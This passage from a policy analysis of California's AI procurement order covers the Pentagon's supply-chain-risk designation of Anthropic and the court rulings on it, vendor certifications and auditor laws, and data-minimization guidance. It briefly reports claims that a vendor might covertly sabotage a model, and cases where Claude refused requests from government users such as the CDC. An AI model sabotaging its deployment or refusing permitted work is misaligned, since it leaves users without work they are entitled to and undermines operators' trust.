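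In court, the government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that many other suppliers could do the same, and that the government's only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

The Pentagon's behavior also makes the fear of sabotage hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The government could reasonably have chosen to buy its military AI elsewhere, but it had a much weaker case for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

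### Four rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to actions taken under them go to different courts. So Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in federal district court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court | Temporarily blocked the designation under the defense statute and the two February 27 directives |
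| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the exclusion under the second statute while the case went on |
| August 27 | District court | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit's judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon acquires AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

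The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. The defense statute, which Lin considered, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, since Hegseth never told Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and Michael wrote a risk assessment that the rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

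The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

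The judges also disagreed about the Constitution, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin also held that Anthropic was entitled to advance notice because the government had shown no urgency. Katsas thought that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough.

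The September ruling worried other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

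Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not decided by November 20 and seems not to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, although Lin has ruled against the broader federal ban.

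### Whether the clause covers Anthropic

Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) says that paragraph 2 is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. But "new" designations most naturally means those made after the order, and Anthropic's was made almost four weeks before it. A CalMatters story in Newsday is consistent with this reading, describing what California would do "the next time" the federal government labels a company.

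The Pentagon reconsidered its decision that spring, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit on June 4 that it had received the result. The Pentagon evidently kept the exclusion, since the case continued and the court added a second petition to it. The CISO could get around the date by treating the June decision as a new designation, though it is more natural to see it as confirming the old one.

The CISO may review "other federal procurement changes" regardless of their date, so Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic could qualify. However, such a review leads only to a recommendation, and DGS and CDT would not have to issue guidance.

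The CISO does not appear to have published a review of any designation, and DGS and CDT do not appear to have issued guidance under paragraph 2. The CISO could have conducted a review internally. But if there has been no new designation since March, the CISO has not yet had to act.

### What a state department can buy anyway

California didn't need the CISO's permission to keep using Claude. Both federal statutes govern purchases for federal systems, and neither prohibits a state from buying a product with its own money for its own work. For example, California made its half-price agreement with Anthropic despite the federal label, and apparently without a finding from the CISO (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*).

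Guidance could still make a practical difference, because a designation can scare off customers that it doesn't legally bind. Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that federal contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

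A state purchasing officer might be just as cautious. Departments have to check the vendor of any tool rated moderate or high risk against federal security standards, and someone doing that check could easily take a Pentagon designation as a reason to choose another product. DGS and CDT could settle the question for every department with a short notice.

The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation doesn't automatically stop a state from spending federal grant money on Claude. Federal grant rules have generally let states follow their own purchasing procedures, with exceptions such as a ban on buying certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The designation is also different from a debarment, which is a formal finding that a company is unfit for federal contracts. A debarment usually extends to contracts paid for with grants.

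But a federal agency can put conditions on its grants, and it must approve some projects before paying for them. California's Department of Health Care Services uses Claude to help run Medicaid, and the federal government pays a large share of that program's costs, including its computer systems. If federal officials refused to pay for a system because it contained Claude, guidance from DGS and CDT could not force them to pay. The state would have to remove Claude, pay the federal share itself or go to court.

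The CISO has the least discretion over contracts with the Pentagon. The 2018 act allows the Pentagon to bar an excluded supplier from the work its contractors do for it, so a state department doing such work would have to do it without Claude, whatever the CISO thought of the designation. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Read literally, it would have made a department choose between a military contract and using Claude for its own office memos. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this, and it is the clearest example in the dispute of something the CISO could have called improper.

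### What "improper" might mean

Most designations will be harder to judge, and the result will depend on how the CISO interprets "improper." The word could mean that the designation is illegal, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the risk doesn't matter for the state's purposes.

If "improper" means illegal, the CISO has to follow the courts. In early September, a week after Lin's ruling, the CISO could have called Anthropic's designation improper with some confidence. By the end of the month, a federal appeals court had upheld the exclusion under the other statute. A finding that changes with each ruling would not help a department much when it signs a three-year contract. A security chief also has no special skill in predicting appeals.

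The CISO is better suited to judging the evidence. The CISO could ask whether Anthropic can access a deployed model, who tests new versions and whether anyone has found tampering. The technical evidence for sabotage on the public record is weak. But the CISO would also have to consider the refusals that Katsas relied on, which are real even if nobody intended harm.

The CISO can best judge a federal designation against the state's own needs. The Department of Motor Vehicles has no use for autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's refusal to support them doesn't affect it. Another incident in the case, from 2025, is more relevant to California. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. California's public health department could run into similar refusals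 if it asked about a dangerous pathogen during an outbreak. It should test for that before it depends on Claude, even if the CISO decides that the Pentagon's designation was baseless.

A company's software might have a serious security flaw even if an agency designated the company out of spite and violated required procedures. If the CISO called the designation improper on legal grounds, departments might assume the software was safe. DGS and CDT could prevent this by stating in any guidance that the usual risk assessment still applies.

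### The June export controls

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Paragraph 2 doesn't cover this kind of action. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request.

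The Commerce Department had not designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the CISO had nothing to review under the main part of the clause. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, not what the government buys, so calling the action a "procurement change" would be a stretch. OpenAI's case fits the wording even less, since the company agreed to a request.

A finding by the CISO would not have helped in any case, because DGS and CDT can allow departments to buy a product but can't supply one that its maker has withdrawn. When the state announced its discount on Claude on June 29, Anthropic's two best models had been unavailable for more than two weeks. A department that had built a service on either model would have needed an older version of Claude or another company's product. Poppy's choice of models is more useful to the state in this kind of interruption than paragraph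 2.

The June action also shows how much the federal government can do without a designation. It can use export controls, attach conditions to grants, or privately ask a company to hold back a product. Even if California successfully resisted a designation, a federal official who wanted to punish a company could still use these methods.

### Whether a security chief should decide

Protection from political retaliation is a good reason to have the review. Lin found that the government had made a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance." If a company labeled for that reason also lost its state customers, the punishment would be much heavier, and other suppliers would have more reason to keep quiet. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic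 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

California also has an ordinary interest in choosing its own suppliers. It needs tools that protect taxpayers' records and answer questions correctly, whereas the Pentagon has to consider whether a tool will work in a war. If the state copied federal designations automatically, it would lose good products for reasons unrelated to its own work.

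The main objection is that the CISO may not see the evidence. This hardly matters in Anthropic's case, because the government filed its entire record publicly and the CISO could read everything that Lin read. But both statutes also cover foreign suppliers, and the most important evidence against a foreign supplier may be a secret intelligence report. The defense statute allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses. Some state officials hold federal security clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to see a particular file.

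Suppose the Pentagon designates a maker of network equipment and publishes only a vague explanation. The CISO might find no public evidence of a flaw and conclude that the designation is improper, even though the proof is in a classified file. The state could then install compromised equipment in its data center. The CISO should decline to make a finding in such a case. The order allows this, since it sets no deadline and departments remain free to buy in the meantime.

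The review could also damage the CISO's office. The CISO works in a department under the governor, who has opposed the Trump administration on AI policy. The CISO would embarrass the governor by finding a designation proper and would seem to be obeying him by finding it improper. Either result could weaken the CISO's authority on ordinary matters, such as telling a department to fix an insecure system. State security teams also depend on federal agencies for warnings about attacks, and an open quarrel over a designation might make it harder for them to cooperate.

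The CISO might also favor Anthropic, because it is based in San Francisco and losing it would cost CDT money and create more work. Paragraph 2 applies to companies from anywhere, but nobody can tell whether the CISO would treat a Texas company the same way until one is designated.

CDT could address much of this criticism by adopting a written standard before the next designation. Without a new order from the governor, it could limit the CISO to technical questions, leave legal ones to the state's lawyers, and commit to publishing the reasons for each finding, apart from details that would help an attacker. Departments could then rely on the findings, and a company from another state could check whether the CISO had applied the same test to it as to Anthropic.

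## Certifications for AI vendors and the power to bar contractors

Paragraphs 1 and 3 of the order concern companies that sell to the state. The recommendations on vendor certifications and contractor responsibility were due on July 28, 2026. The offices may well have sent them to the governor on time, but neither set appears to be public, and in early December vendors still had no published text to prepare for.

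Press coverage described new vendor requirements prematurely. The Bloomberg Government commentary predicted that new standards would start controlling access to state contracts on July 28, when only recommendations were due. In September, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) described California as already requiring vendors to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, but the state does not seem to have issued any certification under the order requiring this.

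### What a company would sign

Suppose a company wants to sell the public health department a tool that makes images for leaflets. On illegal content, it might explain that it blocks requests for sexual images of real people and checks uploads against lists of known abuse images. On bias, it might name the employee who reviews tests for stereotypes and describe what happens when the tool fails a test. On civil rights, it would probably have little to write about voting or detention, and the words "as applicable" in the order should let it leave them out.

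The order doesn't define "harmful bias" or "human autonomy." It lists free speech among the rights to protect, which can conflict with the ban on illegal content. A stricter filter for sexual images will block more lawful ones, such as a drawing for a leaflet on breast exams. The company would need to know whether the state considers it worse to block lawful images or to let illegal ones through.

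The certification might cover only the tool the department buys, or it might cover everything the company sells to anyone. The order refers to preventing "the misuse of their technologies," which could mean either.

Many state contractors sell AI that someone else built. SymSoft, for example, supplies the tax call center's tool, but Anthropic trained the model inside it. SymSoft can explain how it removes callers' personal information, but it has to rely on Anthropic for information about the model's bias testing. A certification from the contractor alone would therefore miss much of the important information about the AI, unless DGS and CDT also asked the model's developer for a statement.

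### What an attestation leaves unchecked

An attestation is a vendor's own account of its safeguards. It costs the state very little and covers every bidder, but it is weaker evidence than the other common methods provide.

| Method | Who does the work | What the state learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The vendor | Which safeguards the vendor claims to have | The safeguards may not work |
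| Test | The vendor, the state or an outside expert | How often the product fails on chosen cases | Real use may differ from the test |
| Audit | An outside auditor with access to records and systems | Whether the vendor follows its own rules | The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Contract warranty | The vendor promises a result, and the state enforces it | Little before the contract starts | The state may discover a breach only after someone has suffered harm |

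If the image company has no filter, its attestation is false. If its filter misses one banned request in twenty, the attestation is true, and only a test would reveal the problem. If the company switches the filter off after winning the contract, the attestation was true when the company signed it, so the state would have no complaint under the certification unless the company had also promised to keep the filter running or report changes.

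Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26*, a commentary by two of the law firm's procurement lawyers, predicts that the state will use the California False Claims Act against vendors that make false attestations. Under the act, a company that knowingly uses a false statement to get paid can owe three times the state's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The state would rarely discover the fraud on its own, but an employee who knows about it can sue on the state's behalf and keep part of the money.

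These penalties work best against specific statements. A prosecutor could show that a company lied about checking every upload against a list, but would find it much harder to prove that "we take reasonable steps to reduce harmful bias" was false. The duty to explain the safeguards may therefore be more useful than the duty to attest to them, provided DGS and CDT reject vague explanations. They could also copy the explanation into the contract as a warranty, so that the state could enforce it without proving that the company knew the explanation was false.

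### Two laws that could supply the checking

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside AI auditors. SB 813 has GovOps designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Auditors may charge the company they review, but SB 813 bars verification organizations from accepting payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not review a system they helped design, and the people doing an audit may not seek a job with the company during it. An auditing firm can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the same system at the company within the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Auditors who want repeat business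 will still have some reason to be lenient, and the laws address this mainly through misconduct reports, removal from the registry and a duty to keep records for ten years.

An AB 1405 audit report must describe the evidence, the deficiencies, and anything the auditor could not assess. It must also state whether the company has followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope. An attestation can't supply this information. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to share it with a department considering the product, so DGS would have to ask for it in the bidding documents.

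AB 1405 may also not cover audits of the vendor certification. It applies to audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law," and the certification might not qualify if it is only a purchasing term. The auditor would then not have to register or follow the independence rules. DGS could solve this by writing those rules into its contracts.

SB 813 doesn't require any AI company to hire a verification organization. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Fox-Sowell reports that Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits of major developers. Still, SB 813 doesn't prevent California from requiring a review as a condition of a particular contract. Companies also have a reason to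 volunteer, because an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

The two laws will take a while to help. SB 813 gave GovOps until January 1, 2028, to set its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029, to open the registry. In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom moved these deadlines up to May 1 and December 1, 2027, respectively. He could not change AB 1405's deadline for unregistered auditors to stop selling covered audits, which remains January 1, 2029. For the 13 months after the registry's new deadline, a department might receive an audit from a registered firm or from one that has accepted none of the rules.

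The registry will also cost money. GovOps estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets GovOps recover its reasonable costs through registration fees, which auditors will presumably pass on to the companies they audit.

In November GovOps recommended much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposal for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the Legislature adopted it, a purchasing officer could ask for an existing review instead of relying on the vendor's word or paying for a new one.

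### How California judges contractors now

When the state awards a contract by competitive bidding, it generally has to choose a "responsible" bidder. For public works, the Public Contract Code defines this as a bidder that has shown trustworthiness and the fitness, capacity and experience to do the job. A department can reject the lowest bidder if it thinks that bidder is not responsible. But in a 1972 construction case, the California Supreme Court held that a public body must first tell the bidder about the evidence against it and let it respond, though it doesn't have to hold a full trial.

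A finding of this kind normally affects one contract. Suspension and ineligibility are more serious because they keep a company out of state work for a period. Many separate California laws grant these powers. One allows an agency to suspend a company for up to three years after a conviction for fraud, bribery or collusion connected with a public works contract.

California already requires anyone bidding for a state contract of $100,000 or more to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they comply with the state's main laws against discrimination by businesses and employers. That certification resembles the one in paragraph 1, but it covers how a company treats its customers and employees, not how its AI behaves.

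GovOps could conclude that paragraph 3 requires no reform, because a department can already consider a court ruling on privacy or civil liberties when it judges a bidder's trustworthiness. If the ruling became a separate ground for ineligibility, a department would no longer have to weigh it against the company's price and record. Pillsbury warns that a losing bidder might then protest an award if the department failed to exclude a company that should have been ineligible.

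Adding a new ground for barring contractors would probably require a bill, since the Legislature wrote the existing ones into statute. DGS could more easily add a question about past court rulings to its bidding documents.

### A ruling under appeal

In a hypothetical case, a California trial judge rules in March 2027 that a company selling software for searching license plate records unlawfully sold drivers' locations to data brokers, and orders it to pay damages. The company files an appeal that will take two years. In June, it submits the lowest bid for a three-year state contract.

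Under the present rules, the department could question the company about the ruling and reject it as untrustworthy, or accept its answer and sign. The phrase "judicially determined" in paragraph 3 leaves open whether the state should wait for the appeal. If the first ruling is enough, the company loses the contract in June and won't get it back even if it wins on appeal in 2029. If the ruling must be final, the company could hold drivers' records for nearly two years before the state has to act, and by then the contract is more than half over.

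In similar situations, California has usually waited for appeals to end. One standard contract certification, on companies that defied court orders to obey the National Labor Relations Board, counts only "final unappealable" findings of contempt. The state's standard clause on air and water pollution likewise covers orders that are no longer subject to review. Federal debarment rules are stricter because a civil judgment can count before the appeal ends, though an official can shorten or lift the debarment if a higher court reverses the judgment.

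A California state court's judgment generally doesn't bind the parties in other cases until the appeal is over, while a federal judgment generally binds them at once. A rule that simply referred to binding judgments would thus treat two companies differently for the same conduct, depending on where the plaintiffs sued.

A sensible rule would treat the trial ruling as serious evidence but not as an automatic bar. The company would have to disclose the ruling and show that it had stopped selling location data. The state could then sign a contract that lets it withdraw if the company loses the appeal. This would take more work than keeping a list of banned companies, but it would protect drivers during the appeal without punishing a company for a judge's mistake.

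A large supplier could face the same problem. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Google had invaded the privacy of users who had switched off a tracking setting, and awarded about $425 million. Google said it would appeal. GovOps would have to decide whether a jury's verdict is a judicial determination, and whether a ruling about a phone setting should affect the purchase of an AI model. A bar that applied only to the company signing the contract might not cover Google anyway. Deloitte, for example, used Google's Gemini in the pilot of Caltrans' road safety tool.

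The rule would also give companies a new reason to settle, because a settlement without a court finding would keep them eligible. People who sue over privacy might therefore get better offers. But a rich company can afford to settle more cases than a small one, so the companies the state excluded would not necessarily be the ones that had done the most harm.

### When a state buys and when it regulates

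Under the market participant doctrine, a state can set requirements for the products it buys, as a private customer can, even where federal law would prevent it from imposing the same rule on everyone. The doctrine doesn't cover a state that uses its contracts mainly to control how companies behave outside those contracts.

The closest precedent for paragraph 3 is *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years, as shown by court-enforced orders. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule because Wisconsin was using its purchasing power to punish labor violations, a task Congress had given to the National Labor Relations Board. California's proposal also relies on court findings and would exclude companies for conduct that may be unrelated to the contract.

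California is in a stronger position than Wisconsin was, because Congress has not passed a general privacy law that reserves punishment to a federal agency. The state would be safest if the finding concerned a violation of its own laws. It would have more trouble where Congress has set national rules for a particular kind of data.

To defend the certifications in paragraph 1, California can cite a 2007 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court allowed the Los Angeles area's air quality agency to require state and local governments to buy cleaner vehicles, although federal law generally prevents states from setting their own emission standards. The Ninth Circuit can allow a purchasing rule if it serves the government's own interest in buying well, as a private customer's rule would, or if it is too narrow to be a disguised general policy.

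A certification about the chatbot a department is buying would easily survive a legal challenge, since any careful customer would ask how a product protects users' data. A company that had to describe its safeguards for every customer would have a better case that California was regulating it. Challengers could also quote the preamble, where Newsom wrote that procurement can "shape market behavior." DGS and CDT could reduce the legal risk by limiting the certification to the product and the work under the contract, but this would also weaken its influence on the rest of the market.

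### Federal money and federal purchasing rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to challenge laws the administration considers onerous and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that have them, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026). Ropes & Gray adds that Trump created a task force to bring the lawsuits and told the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws.

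A president can't cancel a state's purchasing rule with an executive order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the rule violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. By the spring of 2026, Congress had twice removed language overriding state AI laws from larger bills, and in September Newsom was still complaining that Congress had not acted. The White House's March plan would exempt state procurement, but it is only a proposal to Congress, so California can't rely on it to protect its broadband money.

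In *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement*, Robledo, Yelovich and colleagues (2026) think federal officials might challenge the order's provisions on watermarking and data minimization as onerous. Such a challenge would be weak, because those provisions direct the state's own departments. The bias certification is a more likely target, because in the December order Trump criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing it might force AI models to produce false results.

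The federal government also uses its contracts to influence AI. An earlier Trump order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles," and the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying it out on the same day as Executive Order 14365. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves, a method much like California's.

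Vendors then got a new federal contract clause. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI in a draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA accepted some of the public comments and issued the clause for new contracts around October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was due to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

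A company could often satisfy both governments. If a benefits chatbot gives Spanish speakers wrong answers more often than English speakers, correcting the errors makes it fairer and more accurate. But if California required a hiring tool to adjust applicants' scores so that different groups passed at equal rates, federal officials would probably call that ideological bias. Robledo and colleagues note that the order refers to governance and safeguards and doesn't require particular outputs. As long as DGS and CDT keep to that, they can avoid a direct conflict.

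Contractors have faced such conflicts before. Morgan Lewis compares the situation to employment rules since early 2025, when the federal government began prohibiting diversity programs that some states still required of their contractors. Setting up an AI product differently for each customer is easier than running two hiring policies, but a company still has to keep its statements to the two governments consistent.

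### A strong lever or a modest order

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) makes the best case for using contracts. Its analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Since some contracts last a decade or more, a missing clause can be hard to add later.

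Those percentages are a crude measure of protection, because one enforceable clause on bias can do more than ten vague ones. Still, they show that states could ask vendors for more without passing new AI laws. The Federation of American Scientists recommends standard clauses based on the federal government's AI risk framework, stricter reviews for riskier purchases, and a fact sheet from every AI vendor before a contract is awarded or renewed. California had a similar vendor fact sheet until CDT retired it in February 2025, and the new certifications could collect some of the same information.

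The Bloomberg Government commentary argues that the order gives AI rules "teeth" and that procurement is faster than legislation and harder to undo than policy. Events since have not supported this. In the eight months after Newsom signed the order, the state published no certification, while the Legislature finished SB 813 and AB 1405. A later governor could drop a certification without a vote, but would need the Legislature to repeal either law.

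Ropes & Gray calls the order "legally modest in its ambition" because it only starts a process that may or may not lead to new contract terms, and that description still fits. The firm also thinks self-certification may survive a federal challenge better than detailed mandates. If so, the state is accepting less assurance in return for less legal risk, which is reasonable for low-risk products.

Pillsbury warns of uncertainty, compliance costs and barriers to entry, though it also expects certified companies to gain an advantage. It sees "no harm" in companies adopting the eventual recommendations as best practices, but adopting them is easier for a company with a legal department. If the paperwork and legal advice cost $20,000, that would be 2 percent of a $1 million contract, about the median in the national set of 2023 contracts that the Federation of American Scientists examined. For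 a small company with a $50,000 contract, it would be 40 percent, and an outside audit could cost more than the contract is worth.

DGS and CDT could keep small vendors in the market by requiring only a short statement for low-risk tools and reserving audits for products that affect people's benefits, jobs or safety. CDT already varies its own paperwork by risk. DGS and CDT could also let a company use one certification for bids to every department until its product changes, so it pays for certification only once.

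## Guidance on collecting less data and on marking AI-made images

Paragraphs 4(f) and 5 of the order cover the personal data that state departments collect and the images they publish. ODI has published the data minimization toolkit that paragraph 4(f) calls for. CDT's guidance on watermarking AI-made images, due on July 28, 2026, does not seem to be public.

### Why AI makes old records riskier

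ODI's data team, CalData, runs the toolkit. Its guidance is advisory, but a department that keeps personal information it doesn't need may already be breaking the law. CalData's *Best practices and relevant laws and regulations* explains that, under the Information Practices Act of 1977, California departments may keep only personal information that is "relevant and necessary" to a lawful purpose.

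GenAI makes old records much easier to use. To learn about someone, an employee once had to open a benefits file, a license application and a scanned letter in three separate systems. An AI tool with access to all three can read them in seconds, match the names despite a misspelling and summarize what it finds. Caltrans' road safety tool already combines records this way to study places, and the same technique would work for studying people.

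Combining records can also identify people whose names are missing from the data. CalData's *Conducting risk and necessity assessments* gives the example of a person's age and city, which might identify them when matched with public records. A full birth date is much more identifying than an age. In a zip code with 30,000 residents and birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, about 36 percent of residents would have a unique birth date, and about 60 percent would have a unique combination of birth date and gender. About 375 residents would share each birth year.

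Newsom hopes GenAI will help find fraud, which often means comparing records that residents supplied for different purposes. This is in some tension with purpose limitation, one of the two main principles in CalData's *Data minimization 101*. Under that principle, a department that collects an address to mail benefits can't use it for outreach without asking first. A department could probably justify a search for fraud, but it should have to do so before it connects the databases. The other principle is to open or share only the data a job requires, so an employee checking eligibility for a student grant has no reason to read someone's full medical history.

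The toolkit's guides to basics, good practice and risk don't mention AI. Departments still need the GenAI risk assessment and each tool's terms to answer questions such as whether an employee may paste a case file into an AI assistant.

### How the toolkit works

CalData's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* directs departments to guides according to what they need to do. The guides on risk and good practice together describe a review with five steps:

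1. The department maps its data. Staff review forms, follow the data to other offices and contractors, check databases and backups, and list what the department holds, why, who can see it and for how long.
2. It defines a specific purpose for each item.
3. It asks whether the program could work without the item or with something less intrusive, such as a zip code instead of a full address.
4. It weighs the benefit against the privacy risk, which grows with the amount of data, its sensitivity and the time the department keeps it.
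5. It deletes, destroys or anonymizes data that it no longer needs once the retention period ends.

In Step 3, CalData tells departments not to collect data just because they might find a use for it later. This matters for AI projects because their developers may want to keep everything in case it improves a model.

For step 5, CalData's *Best practices for data minimization* recommends regular reviews and, where possible, automated deletion. Departments can't always delete a field as soon as they decide it is unnecessary, because they may have a retention schedule approved by the Secretary of State, but they can immediately stop collecting it from new applicants. Anonymizing old records protects privacy less than deleting them, because a file without names may still contain birth dates and zip codes that could identify people.

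The toolkit has something for nearly every item on the order's list:

| The order's request | CalData's response |
|---|---|
| Best practices | A guide to collection, retention, disposal and security |
| Templates | A section for state-specific templates and examples |
| Special contract provisions | A guide to putting data minimization into vendor contracts |
| Program review checklists | Lists of questions for departments to answer |
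| Support for selected departments | An email address for questions, but no named departments |

CalData has not dated the toolkit, so it is unclear whether ODI met the July 28 deadline. The checklists consist mostly of questions such as "Who has access to data?", and a manager could answer them all honestly without changing anything. CalData doesn't ask departments to submit their answers to these questions or to the necessity test.

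Direct help would probably achieve more, because a team that has used the same form for 20 years may need an outsider to question it. But ODI already had a backlog when Newsom gave it this task, and the toolkit doesn't indicate which departments, if any, ODI has helped.

### A benefits form, field by field

Suppose the state uses its own money to pay a one-time heating grant to low-income people aged 60 or over. The program's rules don't mention immigration status, but its form asks for it, along with a Social Security number and birth date.

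| Field | Purpose | Less intrusive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | Checking income against tax records | Other proof of income | Keep only if the program actually runs the check |
| Birth date | Confirming that the applicant is at least 60 | An employee checks an ID and ticks "60 or over" | Replace with a checkbox |
| Immigration status | None under the program's rules | None needed | Remove |

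The Social Security number is the hardest of the three to judge. If the department uses the number only to catch duplicate applications, it could compare names and addresses instead. If the department needs the number to verify income, it should store the number apart from the case file, as CalData recommends for sensitive data, and link the two with a random case number. An AI tool could then summarize cases without reading the Social Security number.

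The tax agency may also need the birth date to find the right record. If so, the department has to collect the full date, but it could still show only the checkbox to the employees who handle the grant.

The answer for immigration status would change if federal law made that status a condition of the benefit. The department might then ask whether the applicant belongs to an eligible group, without asking for the exact status or for anything about relatives who aren't applying. It would have to check whether the law allows it to collect only that much information.

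CalData could treat immigration status more carefully. It lists the status as personal information but not among its examples of "sensitive" data, which gets stricter protection. Those examples are Social Security numbers, medical records, financial accounts and criminal records. They are only examples, but a department that used them as a checklist would protect bank account numbers more strictly than immigration status, even though disclosing someone's status could lead to their deportation. CalData also suggests telling people if their data might reach the federal government. This warning may deter eligible applicants, which is another reason not to ask unnecessary questions.

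The department also has to look at any box for additional comments. An applicant might write there that a relative has no papers, and an AI summary could copy this into the case notes. CalData prefers checkboxes and dropdown menus partly because they collect simpler data.

Collecting less data can make a tool's unequal effects harder to detect. If the form doesn't ask for an applicant's language or ethnicity, the department can't easily find out whether a GenAI tool delays some groups' applications more than others'. CalHR has the same problem with its resume tool, which saves no resumes. A voluntary, anonymous survey could provide some of this information without adding it to anyone's file.

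### Visible marks, hidden marks and provenance data

An image can carry a visible mark, such as the words "Made with AI" in a corner. It can also carry a hidden watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people don't notice but software can detect. Provenance data describes where a file came from and how someone has changed it. It is often metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the picture. A company can sign the metadata digitally so that software can tell if anyone alters it later.

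The order directs CDT to follow sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the California AI Transparency Act. The Legislature passed the act in 2024, and it took effect on August 2, 2026, seven months later than first planned. The act's original duties covered images, video and audio but not text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

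Those duties had been in effect for about eight weeks when Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30. The bill rewrote both sections and took effect immediately.

| | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
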